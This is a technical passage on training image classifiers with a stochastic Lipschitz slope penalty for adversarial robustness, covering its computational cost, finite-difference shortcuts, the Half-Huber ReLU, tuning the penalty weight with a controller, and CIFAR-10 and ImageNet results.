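Some passes take more computation than others, so counting the large multiplications per layer gives a better estimate than counting passes. A forward pass takes one, to apply the layer's weights. A backward pass that updates the weights takes two, one to carry the gradient to the previous layer and one to compute the weight gradients. Ordinary training therefore takes three. The slope pass adds one, because it doesn't compute the weight gradients, and differentiating it adds two, for a total of six, twice as many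 as ordinary training.

Etmann (2019) supports this way of counting in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*. He proves that, for fully connected, convolutional and similar layers, differentiating the backward operation requires only operations that ordinary backpropagation already uses.

| Training method | Passes | Multiplications relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 1 |
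| One random logit | about 5 | 2 |
| PGD-7 adversarial training | 16 | 5.7 |
| Full Jacobian, 10 classes | about 32 | 11 |
| Full Jacobian, 1,000 classes | about 3,000 | 1,001 |

Measured times agree fairly well with these estimates. Hoffman and colleagues timed training with one random projection, which needs the same passes as one random logit. This took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training for a small network on handwritten digits, and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the largest increase they observed. Data loading and other fixed overhead probably explain the lower ratio for the small network.

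*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) reports that two seven-step adversarial training runs on CIFAR-10 took 10.8 and 12.1 hours, against 2.06 hours for ordinary training. The runs therefore took 5.3 and 5.9 times as long as ordinary training, on either side of the estimated 5.7. One random draw thus takes about a third as much computation as seven-step adversarial training. On ImageNet, each run by Woods and colleagues took roughly a week with the penalty alone and several weeks when they added adversarial training.

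Etmann also found a way to cut the calculations for a full Jacobian penalty by up to a third when the activation functions are piecewise linear, such as ReLU. ReLU's second derivative, φ″, is zero, so backpropagating through the original forward pass adds nothing to the penalty's gradient. Even with this reduction, the full Jacobian penalty remains impractical for ImageNet.

### Replacing the second differentiation with a finite difference

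Finlay and Oberman avoid double backpropagation by measuring a slope as a difference between two points. Theirs is an input-gradient penalty, which acts on the slope of the classification loss ℓ instead of the logits. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and divide it by its length, which gives a direction d.
2. Detach d from the computation graph, so that the software treats it as a constant.
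3. Evaluate the loss a short distance h along d, with h = 0.01.
4. Penalise ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)², which approximates the squared length of the gradient.

If the loss is 0.50 at the image and 0.53 at the shifted image, the estimated slope is 0.03/0.01 = 3 and the penalty is 9, before multiplying by its weight. The formula contains only two ordinary loss values, so the software can differentiate it with respect to the network's weights in the usual way. The same procedure works for a randomly drawn logit, with that logit replacing ℓ in all four steps and the result multiplied by ψ/N.

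Finlay and Oberman found finite differences about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks for handwritten digits, and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. Finite differences need seven multiplications per layer and double backpropagation needs six, so the gain more likely comes from the software being better optimised for ordinary passes and not having to store a graph of the gradient computation.

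Training with the penalty took 5.1 to 5.2 hours on CIFAR-10, about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training. On ImageNet, it took 32.6 to 33.9 hours on four graphics cards, compared with 20.3 hours without the penalty. The paper describes this as 50% more time, but its listed hours give an increase of 61% to 67%. The CIFAR-10 ratio is higher than the factor of two that Hoffman and colleagues measured with double backpropagation. Which method is faster evidently depends on the network and the software, so both are worth timing on the intended network.

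A finite difference measures how much the loss actually rises over the distance h, including the effect of any bend in the function along the way. Finlay and Oberman regard this as an advantage, because a gradient computed only at the image misses a rise that begins just beside it. But h must be small enough for the result to approximate the slope at the image, and large enough that rounding errors don't swamp the difference. With h = 0.0001, the loss in the example would rise by only 0.0003, which is less than the gap of about 0.0005 between neighbouring 16-bit numbers just above 0.5.

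*CLIP* (Bungert, Raab and colleagues, 2021) also uses differences, but between pairs of inputs. It shifts both inputs in each pair to increase the ratio of output change to input change, then penalises the largest ratio among the pairs. The stochastic Lipschitz loss instead averages over slopes at the training images. In CLIP, one backward pass can compute both the weight gradients and the gradients for shifting the inputs.

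### Cheaper estimates from 2026

Several papers from 2026 estimate Jacobian norms by choosing a random direction in the input instead of a random logit. If v is a list of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the squared length of Jv equals ‖J‖_F² on average, as does the squared length of a random mixture of rows. The variance is also the same as with normal weights on the logits. For the Jacobian with rows (3, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), it is 212 in both cases.

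*Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026) computes Jv with forward-mode differentiation, which calculates the derivative during the forward pass and gives the change in all outputs at once. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* draws ten directions at each epoch, as a compromise between computation and accuracy. For a classifier, the experiments with one draw or projection suggest starting with a single direction, since more draws brought no measurable gain there.

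A finite difference, (f(x + hv) − f(x)) / h, can approximate Jv in place of forward mode. This removes the backward pass to the input and leaves two forward and two backward passes. It takes as many multiplications as one random logit with double backpropagation, but uses only ordinary operations. The step h has to be small because v has a length of about √N. On CIFAR-10 that is 55, so h = 0.01 would move the image by an L2 distance of 0.55, more than the usual attack limit of 0.5. To keep the shift at 0.01, h has to be about 0.0002.

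*Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses such a difference to replace a backward pass through a reference network with one additional forward pass. Reducing computation this way is easier there because the reference network's weights stay fixed, so training doesn't have to differentiate with respect to them. Changing one input element at a time takes as many forward passes as there are elements. To avoid this, *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026) uses masks to change many elements together, and proves that the result bounds the sparsity of the Jacobian from above and below. This estimator can't directly replace the stochastic Lipschitz loss because it estimates sparsity rather than the Frobenius norm.

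These methods come from work on dynamical systems, image generation and translation between data domains. They should require a similar amount of computation when used to train classifiers, but their effect on robustness against attack needs to be tested separately.

### Why ReLU is awkward, and the Half-Huber ReLU

ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so its second derivative φ″ is zero everywhere except at zero, where the slope jumps. In the one-neuron network, take w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3, x = 1 and b = −1.9. The neuron's input is 0.1, so it is active, the slope of the output is 6 and the penalty is 36. Lowering b to −2.1 switches the neuron off and reduces the penalty to 0. But the derivative of the penalty with respect to b is zero at both settings, so the penalty contributes nothing to the gradient descent update of b.

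Varga and colleagues point out that the penalty does not update the biases and is a discontinuous function of the weights, but they saw no training difficulties that they could attribute to either problem. They suspect that a single update rarely changes the set of active neurons for a given image by much. Etmann argues that training on batches also helps. Different images cause jumps in the penalty at different weight values, so the average over a batch changes more gradually than the penalty for one image.

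Woods and colleagues were less willing to rely on this and designed a smoother activation function, the Half-Huber ReLU. For a neuron input u and a constant d, it is

- 0 if u is below 0;
- d·u² if u is between 0 and 1/(2d);
- u − 1/(4d) if u is larger.

Adjacent pieces have the same value and slope where they meet. At u = 0, the first two pieces both have value 0 and slope 0. At u = 1/(2d), the second and third pieces both have value 1/(4d), since d/(4d²) = 1/(2d) − 1/(4d) = 1/(4d), and both have slope 1, since 2d/(2d) = 1. Only the second derivative jumps, from 0 to 2d at u = 0 and back to 0 at u = 1/(2d).

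Woods and colleagues tested only d = 1, which makes the function curved between 0 and 0.5. In the one-neuron network with b = −1.9, the activation's slope is then 0.2 instead of 1, so the output's slope is 1.2 and the penalty is 1.44. The derivative of the penalty with respect to b is 28.8, so gradient descent lowers b and moves the neuron towards switching off. A neuron with an input above 0.5 still gets no such gradient, because the function is straight there.

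On CIFAR-10 with a strong penalty (ψ = 12,000), replacing ReLU with the Half-Huber ReLU raised clean accuracy from 56.5% to 78.0% and the accuracy-robustness area (ARA) from 0.0110 to 0.0125. These results aren't directly comparable, because the same ψ may constrain the network less with the Half-Huber ReLU. That function is less steep in its curved part, which shrinks some slopes without any training.

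Woods and colleagues therefore also trained a ReLU network with ψ adjusted to give a similar clean accuracy, 77.1%. Its ARA was lower than the Half-Huber network's 0.0125. They also computed a second area, using attacks that must push the correct class's probability below that of a random guess, and the ReLU network scored 0.0194 and the Half-Huber network 0.0261. Half-Huber improves robustness at similar accuracy, which is better evidence for it than the 21.5-point accuracy gain at equal ψ.

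The original table labels the adjusted ReLU network ψ = 220, but that can't be right, because the same table gives 84.5% accuracy for a ReLU network with ψ = 220. Accuracy fell as ψ rose in these experiments, so the true value probably lies between 220 and 12,000. Anyone repeating the comparison would do better to search for a ψ that gives the same accuracy than to copy the label.

The comparison may understate the Half-Huber ReLU's advantage. Woods and colleagues note that the smoother function also makes gradients easier for an attack to follow, so their attack may have missed more weaknesses in the ReLU networks. A control experiment supports the idea that the benefit comes from differentiating slopes. The two functions performed almost equally under adversarial training with no slope penalty. Accuracy was 84.4% with the Half-Huber ReLU and 84.3% with ReLU, and the ARA was 0.0126 and 0.0122,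 respectively.

Making the network about four times as deep also helped only with the smoother function. It raised accuracy from 77.8% to 79.9% with the Half-Huber ReLU at ψ = 14,000, but lowered it from 56.5% to 55.2% with ReLU. Other smooth functions may also work, since Rodríguez-Muñoz and Wang (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found that the success of an input-gradient penalty depends critically on smooth activations. Max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small patch, has a similar defect because its slopes jump when a different value becomes the largest. For ImageNet, Woods and colleagues replaced the network's initial max pooling with average pooling.

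### Practical faults and their signs

The easiest mistake to overlook is computing g without recording how it depends on the weights. In PyTorch, the library that Woods and colleagues used, the function that computes g records this only if the programmer sets `create_graph=True`. By default, it also frees the graph of the forward pass, which the classification loss still needs, so differentiating the total loss stops with an error. Setting only `retain_graph=True`, as the error message suggests, keeps the forward graph but still doesn't record how g depends on the weights. Training then runs and prints a plausible penalty, but the penalty has no effect on the weights. Typically, slopes and accuracy stay the same even when ψ rises a hundredfold. Differentiating the penalty alone reveals the mistake, because PyTorch then reports an error. With finite differences, the program should detach the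 direction d, but never the two loss values.

Summing over the input elements instead of averaging makes the penalty 3,072 times too strong on CIFAR-10, and summing over a batch of 128 images adds another factor of 128. The network may then give every image nearly the same logits, with accuracy near chance. A penalty scaled too small appears to have no effect.

Preprocessing can change the scale too. Hoffman and colleagues divide the pixel values of handwritten digits by 0.3081. Slopes with respect to these rescaled inputs are 0.3081 times the slopes with respect to the original pixels, so their squares are about a tenth as large. A value of ψ chosen for one program can therefore be about ten times too weak or too strong in another that scales its inputs differently. A network with one linear layer is a good test of the code because its slopes are its weights. The penalty, averaged over all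 logits, should equal ψ times the mean squared weight.

The signs of an exploding step are a sudden jump in the loss or in the size of the weight gradients, often followed by NaN values. Woods and colleagues stopped one ImageNet run after 18 epochs, at 20.6% accuracy, because it had become unstable. A run with a hundredth of the weight decay had reached 43.0% by the same point and finished at 50.4%. They suspected that the classification loss, weight decay and slope penalty placed too many competing demands on a small network. Elsewhere they blamed a loss of robustness on the "shock" of suddenly adding the penalty. Starting with a larger ψ recovered much of the lost robustness.

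Training can still become unstable with finite differences. In *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026), a direct finite-difference penalty on an image generator worked only at a weight of 0.0005, and the loss diverged at every larger weight tested. Even the stable run produced worse images than training without the penalty, scoring about 65 against 59, where lower is better. When the loss begins to jump, a lower learning rate or a cap on the length of the weight gradient is a sensible first remedy. If the jumps disappear when ψ is set to zero, the penalty is the likely cause, and its scale is the next thing to check.

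## Setting the strength and choosing among the variants

The weight ψ matters more than any other setting of the stochastic Lipschitz loss. Woods and colleagues tested it and about ten other options on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-44. Varying ψ changed clean accuracy by 36 percentage points, while most other options changed it by less than five. Each setting has only one reported result, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

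### How strong to make the penalty

The runs in the first table used ReLU and one drawn logit per image. The better-than-random (BTR) ARA is the second area mentioned earlier, where an attack must push the correct class's probability below that of a random guess. It doesn't penalise a network for confusing related classes such as cars and trucks, which lowers the ordinary ARA however well the network recognises vehicles.

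The last column shows estimated robust accuracy at an RMSE of 0.009, the usual L2 limit. The estimate assumes that accuracy falls linearly with attack size, which is only roughly true.

| ψ | Clean accuracy | ARA | BTR ARA | Estimated accuracy at RMSE 0.009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2% | 0.0013 | 0.0014 | chance or below |
| 0.55 | 92.5% | 0.0022 | 0.0026 | chance or below |
| 4 | 92.4% | 0.0039 | 0.0048 | 14% |
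| 30 | 90.2% | 0.0059 | 0.0080 | 41% |
| 220 | 84.5% | 0.0083 | 0.0135 | 54% |
| 12,000 | 56.5% | 0.0110 | 0.0347 | 48% |

Raising ψ to 4 triples the ARA without reducing clean accuracy. Beyond that, similar gains in ARA come with increasingly large losses in accuracy. Going from 4 to 30 adds 0.0020 to the ARA and lowers accuracy by 2.2 points. Going from 30 to 220 adds 0.0024 and lowers accuracy by 5.7 points, and the last step adds 0.0027 and lowers it by 28 points.

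The setting ψ = 12,000 gives the best ARA, but ψ = 220 does better on the estimates in the last column because the network with ψ = 12,000 starts with much lower accuracy. On the straight-line estimate, the ψ = 12,000 network keeps some predictive power up to an RMSE of about 0.047, against 0.022 for ψ = 220, but it is the more accurate of the two only beyond about 0.012. The right ψ therefore depends on the size of attack the network has to withstand.

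The best strength also depends on the rest of the network. At ψ = 12,000, replacing ReLU with the Half-Huber ReLU raises the same estimate from 48% to 61%, so a value tuned for one activation function can be far from the best value for another. Since the ARA grew only fivefold while ψ grew 22,000-fold, it makes sense to search in large multiples, as Woods and colleagues did with roughly sevenfold steps over most of the range.

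The penalty weights the squared Frobenius norm by ψ/(VN), where VN is the number of slopes. Keeping the same weight when moving from CIFAR-10 to another dataset therefore means multiplying ψ by the new number of slopes and dividing by CIFAR-10's 30,720. For ImageNet, this multiplies ψ by 4,900. Woods and colleagues used a fixed ψ of 4.8 million on ImageNet, which corresponds to about 980 on CIFAR-10.

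The same arithmetic allows comparison with coefficients from other papers. Hoffman and colleagues multiply the squared norm by half of a coefficient they set to 0.01. For handwritten digits, with 7,840 slopes per image, this equals a ψ of 39, or about 3.7 after correcting for their rescaled pixels. Keeping the corrected weight on CIFAR-10 would take a ψ of about 15. That is between 4, which did not reduce accuracy there, and 30, which reduced it by about two points. A ψ equivalent to 4 is therefore the more cautious first try.

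Hoffman and colleagues chose their coefficient by measuring accuracy on clean inputs and on inputs with white noise. This takes much less computation than attacking every candidate network. But random noise does far less damage than a deliberate change, so noise tests are better for narrowing the range of coefficients than for making the final choice.

### Letting a controller set ψ

Woods and colleagues found ψ hard to interpret, because its effect changes with almost everything else in the training run. They therefore tried fixing the classification loss on the training data instead, and letting a controller find the ψ that produces it:

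ψ = ψ₀ · exp(k · Σ_b c_b), where c_b = ln(L_target / L_b), clipped to lie between −ε_worse and ε_better

L_b is the loss on batch b. When the loss is below target, classification is easy for the network, so c_b is positive and ψ grows; when the loss is above target, ψ shrinks. The sum can never fall below zero, so ψ never falls below ψ₀. Typical settings were ψ₀ = 220, k = 0.02, ε_better = 1 and ε_worse = 0.01.

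Suppose ψ is 1,000, the target is 1.007 and a batch has a loss of 0.80. Then c_b = ln(1.007/0.80) = 0.230, and ψ is multiplied by exp(0.02 × 0.230) = 1.0046, giving 1,004.6. If the next batch has a loss of 1.30, the logarithm is −0.255, but clipping limits it to −0.01, so ψ drops by only 0.2. Undoing the first batch's increase takes 23 such batches. With these settings, ψ rises faster than it falls, so on noisy batches the average loss will tend to settle slightly above the target.

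The target of 1.007 was the final-epoch training loss of an earlier run with ψ fixed at 12,000. Both runs used the Half-Huber ReLU. The controller raised clean accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0% at almost the same ARA, 0.0124 against 0.0125. Under the controller, ψ started at ψ₀ = 0.01 and ended at 14,000. A run with ψ fixed at 14,000 reached 77.8% clean accuracy and an ARA of 0.0131, so the final strength doesn't explain the gain in accuracy.

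Woods and colleagues think this happens because a heavy penalty early in training interferes with learning, whereas a gradual one lets the network learn the task first and then flatten its slopes. If they are right, a simple schedule that raises ψ over the first part of training might do as well as a controller, but they didn't test one. Starting at ψ₀ = 220 with the slower decrease gave 80.1% and 0.0127, between the other two results.

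On ImageNet, the controller gave 45.5% accuracy with a target of 3.1, against 42.9% with ψ fixed at 4.8 million, and the ARA was 0.0041 in both cases. Higher targets, which mean stronger penalties, lowered accuracy without raising the ARA. Accuracy fell to 35.5% at a target of 4.0, where the ARA was unchanged, and to 23.7% at 5.0, where the ARA was 0.0038.

A network that gives each of V classes the same probability has a loss of ln V, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for 1,000. The targets of 1.007 and 3.1 are each about 44% of the corresponding value, which suggests 0.44 · ln V as a starting target for a new task, though only two datasets support this rule. A loss of 1.007 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−1.007), or 37%, for the correct class. The network classifies four images in five correctly, but its predictions are rarely confident, as expected from a penalty that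 shrinks margins.

### Changing what the penalty counts

A fixed target loss makes variants easier to compare, because the controller adjusts ψ separately for each. All runs in the next table used a target of 1.007 and the Half-Huber ReLU. The last column gives the same straight-line estimate as before.

| Variant | Clean accuracy | ARA | BTR ARA | Estimated accuracy at RMSE 0.009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
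| Default, z = 2 | 81.0% | 0.0124 | 0.0263 | 63% |
| z = 1 | 81.2% | 0.0069 | 0.0104 | 48% |
| z = 3 | 78.4% | 0.0139 | 0.0317 | 63% |
| z = 5 | 76.6% | 0.0144 | 0.0325 | 63% |
| Correct class drawn more often | 78.7% | 0.0127 | 0.0277 | 62% |
| Difference of the two leading logits | 80.2% | 0.0131 | 0.0302 | 63% |
| Four times the depth | 82.1% | 0.0128 | 0.0277 | 64% |
| Twice the width | 82.5% | 0.0129 | 0.0286 | 64% |

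Except for z = 1, the variants are hard to distinguish at the usual attack limit. Their gains in ARA come mostly from larger attacks.

**The exponent z.** Doubling a slope doubles its penalty if z is 1, quadruples it if z is 2 and multiplies it by 32 if z is 5. Setting z to 1 gave little more than half the default's ARA, although the guideline behind the method concerns mean absolute slopes, which would suggest that setting. With z = 1, the penalty pushes steep and gentle slopes down equally hard, so a few steep slopes can survive for an L2 attack to exploit. This setting might do better against L∞ attacks, since the sum of absolute slopes determines how much they can change a linear network's output, but the ARA doesn't measure resistance to L∞ attacks.

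On CIFAR-10, raising the exponent z above 2 lowered accuracy and increased the ARA. This tradeoff was somewhat better than the one from raising ψ. Accuracy and ARA were 77.9% and 0.0143 with z = 4, compared with 77.8% and 0.0131 with z = 2 and ψ fixed at 14,000. But on ImageNet, with a target of 5.0, raising z from 2 to 5 lowered accuracy from 23.7% to 19.7% and the ARA from 0.0038 to 0.0035, and only the BTR ARA improved. An exponent of 2 is the safer default, and it is the only one that works with a random projection.

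Woods and colleagues also multiplied the penalty by powers of the summed absolute slopes. Two of these versions differ only by a constant, which the controller absorbs. They scored 81.1% and 80.8%, with ARAs of 0.0082 and 0.0080, which gives a rough idea of how much two runs of the same method can differ.

The dead-zone variant imitates a true Lipschitz constraint by penalising only the part of each slope above a threshold σ. With ReLU and ψ = 12,000, a σ of 0.01 raised clean accuracy from 56.5% to 66.8% and lowered the BTR ARA from 0.0347 to 0.0288. With a σ of 0.05, accuracy was 79.4% and the BTR ARA was 0.0197.

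A smaller ψ without any dead zone gave much the same result, 77.1% and 0.0194. Woods and colleagues concluded that the extra setting brought no benefit, but the dead-zone network was 2.3 points more accurate, so "no clear benefit" is a fairer summary. However, the threshold σ is hard to choose. Even a threshold of 0.05 allows large changes in the output. If the slopes for all 3,072 input elements are at the threshold, the gradient has length 0.05 × 55.4 = 2.8, and an L2 change of 0.5 can move a single logit by 1.4 without incurring any penalty. The typical size of the slopes also changes with ψ, so σ and ψ have to be tuned together. Using the controller with a large z gets closer to a true constraint without adding a threshold.

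**Drawing the correct class more often.** An attacker always has to overcome the correct class, so it seems sensible to flatten that logit first. Woods and colleagues picked the correct class with probability ζ and otherwise drew from all classes as usual. With ζ = 0.2 and ten classes, the correct logit is drawn 28% of the time instead of 10%, and each of the others 8%. The penalty is then an unbiased estimate of a weighted version of the squared Frobenius norm instead of the norm itself.

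With the controller, ζ = 0.2 lowered accuracy by 2.3 points and barely raised the ARA. With ψ fixed at 12,000, the same ζ raised the BTR ARA from 0.0261 to 0.0297 but lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. Larger values of ζ did worse, and at ζ = 0.99 the BTR ARA was down to 0.0191 and accuracy to 72.3%. If training flattens only the correct class's logit, another class's logit can still rise.

**Penalising the difference between the two leading logits.** To fix this, the program uses those forced draws to penalise the gradient of the margin, which is the correct logit minus the highest other logit, instead of the gradient of the correct logit alone. An attacker has to change the margin, and slopes that move both logits together don't affect it.

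With ζ = 0.2, this version recovered most of the lost accuracy. Compared with the default, its accuracy was 0.8 points lower, but its ARA was 6% larger and its BTR ARA 15% larger, and it needs no extra backward pass. Among the changes to the penalty itself, this one is the most worth trying. A control run that added the two logits instead of subtracting them reached 80.7% accuracy but an ARA of only 0.0121. Woods and colleagues had no explanation for the higher accuracy. The lower ARA is easier to explain, since moving both logits together doesn't change the gap between them.

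### Settings outside the penalty

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the logits can drift. Woods and colleagues suspected that the slope penalty then makes mistakes harder to correct, because it is hard to swap the order of two logits stuck at, say, 1 and 2 in a flattened region. They added a second penalty, k_out · Σ y_i², which pulls every logit towards zero.

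They derived its weight by balancing that pull against the classification loss at a chosen confidence s for the correct class:

k_out = (1 − s) / (2y · (1 + (V − 1)(1 − s)))

Here y is the logit that produces confidence s when all other logits are zero. For s = 0.8 and ten classes, y is 3.58 and k_out is 0.2 / (7.17 × 2.8), or about 0.01. For 1,000 classes, k_out is about 0.00006. In a run with fixed ψ, accuracy rose from 78.5% to 78.9% and the BTR ARA fell from 0.0236 to 0.0222. In runs that also used adversarial training, accuracy rose from 65.8% to 68.4% with the controller, and the ARA stayed the same. Woods and colleagues kept the term in most of their experiments but judged that it probably wasn't worth having another setting to tune.

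Weight decay needs tuning mainly on ImageNet. It is equivalent to the slope penalty for a single linear layer, but on CIFAR-10, removing it from everything except the biases lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 77.7% and the ARA from 0.0131 to 0.0126. On ImageNet, the usual strength of 0.0001 caused the unstable run described earlier, and training converged only at 0.000001. Woods and colleagues attributed the instability to the network's small size, though training the same ResNet-18 without the slope penalty was stable.

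Capacity was a limit on CIFAR-10 too, where the penalised networks never reached 100% accuracy even on their training images. Doubling the width or quadrupling the depth gives the network about four times as many weights. With ψ fixed at 14,000, the wider network gained 4.1 points of accuracy, but its BTR ARA fell from 0.0277 to 0.0257. With the controller, both larger networks improved on the ResNet-44 in accuracy and in both areas. A larger network fits the data more easily, and at a fixed ψ the spare capacity goes to classification. The controller raises ψ in response to the lower loss, so part of that capacity goes to flattening the slopes instead. The wider network did slightly better than the deeper one.

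Training for more epochs helps less. Doubling them to 400 at a fixed ψ raised clean accuracy from 78.9% to 80.8% but reduced the BTR ARA from 0.0222 to 0.0214. The mean squared slope had fallen on the training images but risen on the test images, which means the network had overfitted its slopes. The training log doesn't show this, so slopes are worth measuring on held-out images during training.

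### Adding stochastic depth

Stochastic depth, also called DropPath, skips randomly chosen blocks of a network during training. In a residual network each block adds a correction to its input, so skipping a block passes the input through unchanged. *LipsFormer* (2023) and *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) both point out a plausible link to Lipschitz constants. If a block's correction has a Lipschitz constant a, the block contributes a factor of up to 1 + a to the bound on the whole network, and skipping the block reduces this factor to 1. With twelve blocks and a = 0.5, the bound is 1.5¹², or about 130, and skipping each block 10% of the time lowers the average bound to 1.45¹², or about 86. But the lower average applies only to the thinned networks used in training. The trained network is normally used with all its blocks, so its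 bound is still about 130.

Woods and colleagues combined stochastic depth with their penalty at ψ = 30 and found no benefit. Without stochastic depth, the network had 90.2% accuracy and an ARA of 0.0059. Keeping the last block 80% of the time, and earlier blocks more often, gave 89.6% accuracy and the same ARA. Keeping the last block 50% of the time reduced accuracy to 86.8% and ARA to 0.0051. ShakeDrop, a related method that randomly perturbs a block's contribution, did worst, with 83.4% and 0.0043. They again attribute the results to limited capacity, because stochastic depth helps networks that overfit, and theirs was no more accurate on training images than on new ones.

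*Adversarial robustness through Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks* (Nayal, Mousatat and Rasheed, 2025) reports a more favourable result from training a small pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10. The method skips block l of L with probability 1 − κ^(l/L), where κ = 0.7, so it skips later blocks more often. Under PGD-20 with ε = 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 30.4% without skipping to 33.1%, and clean accuracy was almost unchanged at 90.9%. An ordinary linear schedule reduced robust accuracy to 26.0%, although the paper's text describes this schedule as an improvement.

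The two studies asked different questions, because Nayal and colleagues used no slope penalty and so measured what skipping does for an otherwise undefended network. They also started from pretrained weights and trained without data augmentation, which makes overfitting more likely, so random skipping can help more. The ordinary linear schedule, which Woods and colleagues used, didn't help in either study. Neither paper tried the guided schedule together with a slope penalty.

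There are also reasons to treat the 2025 gain with caution. The derivation of the schedule swaps the probabilities of keeping and skipping a layer. For a layer with a Lipschitz constant of 2 and a 10% chance of being skipped, the average is 1.9, but the paper's formula gives 1.1. The paper's example gives the last block a skip rate of about 10%, although the schedule's formula gives 30%. The mean measured local slope was 0.0119 with the guided schedule and 0.0111 without skipping, so flatter slopes can't account for the gain.

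The undefended baseline is also oddly accurate, classifying 30% of images correctly when every pixel value can change by 8/255. Changing every value by that much is an RMSE of 0.031, about ten times the RMSE at which the undefended ResNet-44 of Woods and colleagues does no better than guessing. This suggests that the attack was weaker than its nominal size. For someone already using the stochastic Lipschitz loss, stochastic depth is the last experiment to try.

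### A starting recipe

1. Train once without the penalty. Record the clean accuracy, and the mean squared slope of the logits on held-out images.
2. Add the penalty with a smooth activation function, one drawn logit per image, z = 2 and no dead zone. Leave weight decay as it was.
3. If clean accuracy must not suffer, fix ψ at 4 · VN/30,720 and try values a few times larger until accuracy starts to drop.
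4. If some accuracy is negotiable, use the controller with a target loss near 0.44 · ln V. Scale ψ₀ = 220 by VN/30,720 as well.
5. Attack the trained network at the sizes that matter for the application, and adjust the target. Only then try the difference of the two leading logits with ζ = 0.2, or a wider network.

If training becomes unstable or stalls on a large dataset, reduce weight decay before giving up on the penalty.

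ψ is too low if multiplying it by five leaves clean accuracy where it was and still reduces the slopes on held-out images, because then there is free robustness left to collect. The attacks themselves give a hint too. At ψ = 220 with ReLU, many of the smallest successful changes still looked like random noise, and at 12,000 they looked like deliberate alterations to the object.

ψ is too high if accuracy at the attack size of interest falls along with clean accuracy, even if the ARA is still rising. A training loss that stays close to ln V is a more drastic sign, since the network is then barely distinguishing between classes. With the controller, check where ψ ends up. If it never leaves ψ₀, the loss has not stayed below the target long enough to raise it, and either the target is too low, ψ₀ is too high or the network is too small. If ψ is still climbing steeply when training ends, the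 controller has not caught up, and a larger ψ₀ or k will get it there sooner.

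## How well the trained networks resist attack

For their main comparison on CIFAR-10, Woods and colleagues trained a ResNet-44 in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, with the stochastic Lipschitz loss, and with both. They tested each network with the 450-step attack described earlier, on 1,000 correctly classified test images. The attack starts from the unaltered image and uses no random restarts or gradient-free component like the one in AutoAttack. They published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, and the figures below come from the tables in their preprint.

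### Four networks on CIFAR-10

The last column again gives the straight-line estimate at the usual L2 limit of 0.5.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ARA | BTR ARA | Estimated accuracy at RMSE 0.009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 0.0013 | 0.0014 | chance or below |
| Adversarial training | 87.4% | 0.0107 | 0.0153 | 62% |
| Slope penalty | 68.7% | 0.0151 | 0.0423 | 58% |
| Both | 68.4% | 0.0197 | 0.0450 | 61% |

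The combined network's ARA is 84% larger than that of the adversarially trained network. Most of the extra area comes from attacks larger than those usually tested. The combined network's clean accuracy is 19 points lower, but its accuracy falls more slowly as attacks grow. Woods and colleagues found that the two curves cross at an RMSE of about 0.01, which is an L2 distance of 0.55. At the customary distance of 0.5, adversarial training is still marginally ahead, so someone who expects no larger attacks would lose clean accuracy by choosing the combined network and gain no robustness in return.

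The third row combines the slope penalty with the Half-Huber ReLU, the controller with a target loss of 1.5, the penalty on the difference between the two leading logits, and the term that pulls logits towards zero, so its result reflects all of these changes together. The high target loss explains much of the low clean accuracy, since the same combination with a target of 1.007 reached 80.2%.

Most successful attacks are hard to see, even against the combined network. The preprint's appendix shows the largest changes the attack needed, which visibly alter the object, and more typical changes, which Woods and colleagues call largely imperceptible for all four networks.

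The same group later released a cleaned-up version of its code with four retrained networks. The code's description, reproduced on ecosyste.ms under the title *Example Code for "Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions"*, lists ARAs of 0.0013, 0.0100, 0.0142 and 0.0188, in the same order as the table. The ARAs of the three defended networks are 5% to 7% lower than in the preprint, but their ranking and the ratios between them hardly change. The original results are therefore unlikely to be due to a lucky run, although the retraining isn't an independent replication and was tested with the same attack.

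### The two kinds of adversarial training

Woods and colleagues produced the altered images for adversarial training in two ways. The first closely follows Mądry and colleagues. It takes seven steps of length ε/7 along the gradient of the classification loss, so the altered image can end up as far as ε from the original. The adversarially trained network in the table was trained this way, with ε set to an RMSE of 0.01.

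The method gets worse when ε is much larger. Raising ε to 0.1 lowered the ARA from 0.0107 to 0.0077, although clean accuracy rose slightly. A change of that size is an L2 distance of 5.5, enough to make some trucks look like cars. The network then has to learn to call a car-like image a truck. The BTR ARA, which ignores confusion between related classes, rose from 0.0153 to 0.0205, consistent with this explanation.

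The second form, minimal adversarial training, looks for altered images close to the point where the decision flips. Before each step the program checks the network's answer. If the answer is right, the image moves up the gradient of the loss. If it is wrong, the image moves back towards the original. The steps shrink as the search goes on, and step n of k, counting from zero, has length

ε · 2(k − n) / (k(k + 1))

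With seven steps, the first covers a quarter of ε and the last about a twenty-eighth, and together they add up to ε.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and an image's decision flips at a distance of 0.030 along a straight path. The first step goes to 0.025, where the answer is still right. The second overshoots to 0.046, and the third comes back to 0.029. After seven steps the image is at 0.029 again, just inside the boundary, whereas the standard method would have pushed it to 0.1. A large ε therefore does less damage than in the standard method, because it only limits how far the program may search.

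When a network trains only on such images and a lone image of one class sits among several of another, the search stops close to the lone image, and the network may learn only a very narrow region for that image's class. Woods and colleagues suggest that this caused clean accuracy to drop to 73.8% at ε = 0.1. Filling half of each batch with unaltered images, which they call half-half training, brought it back to 84.4%.

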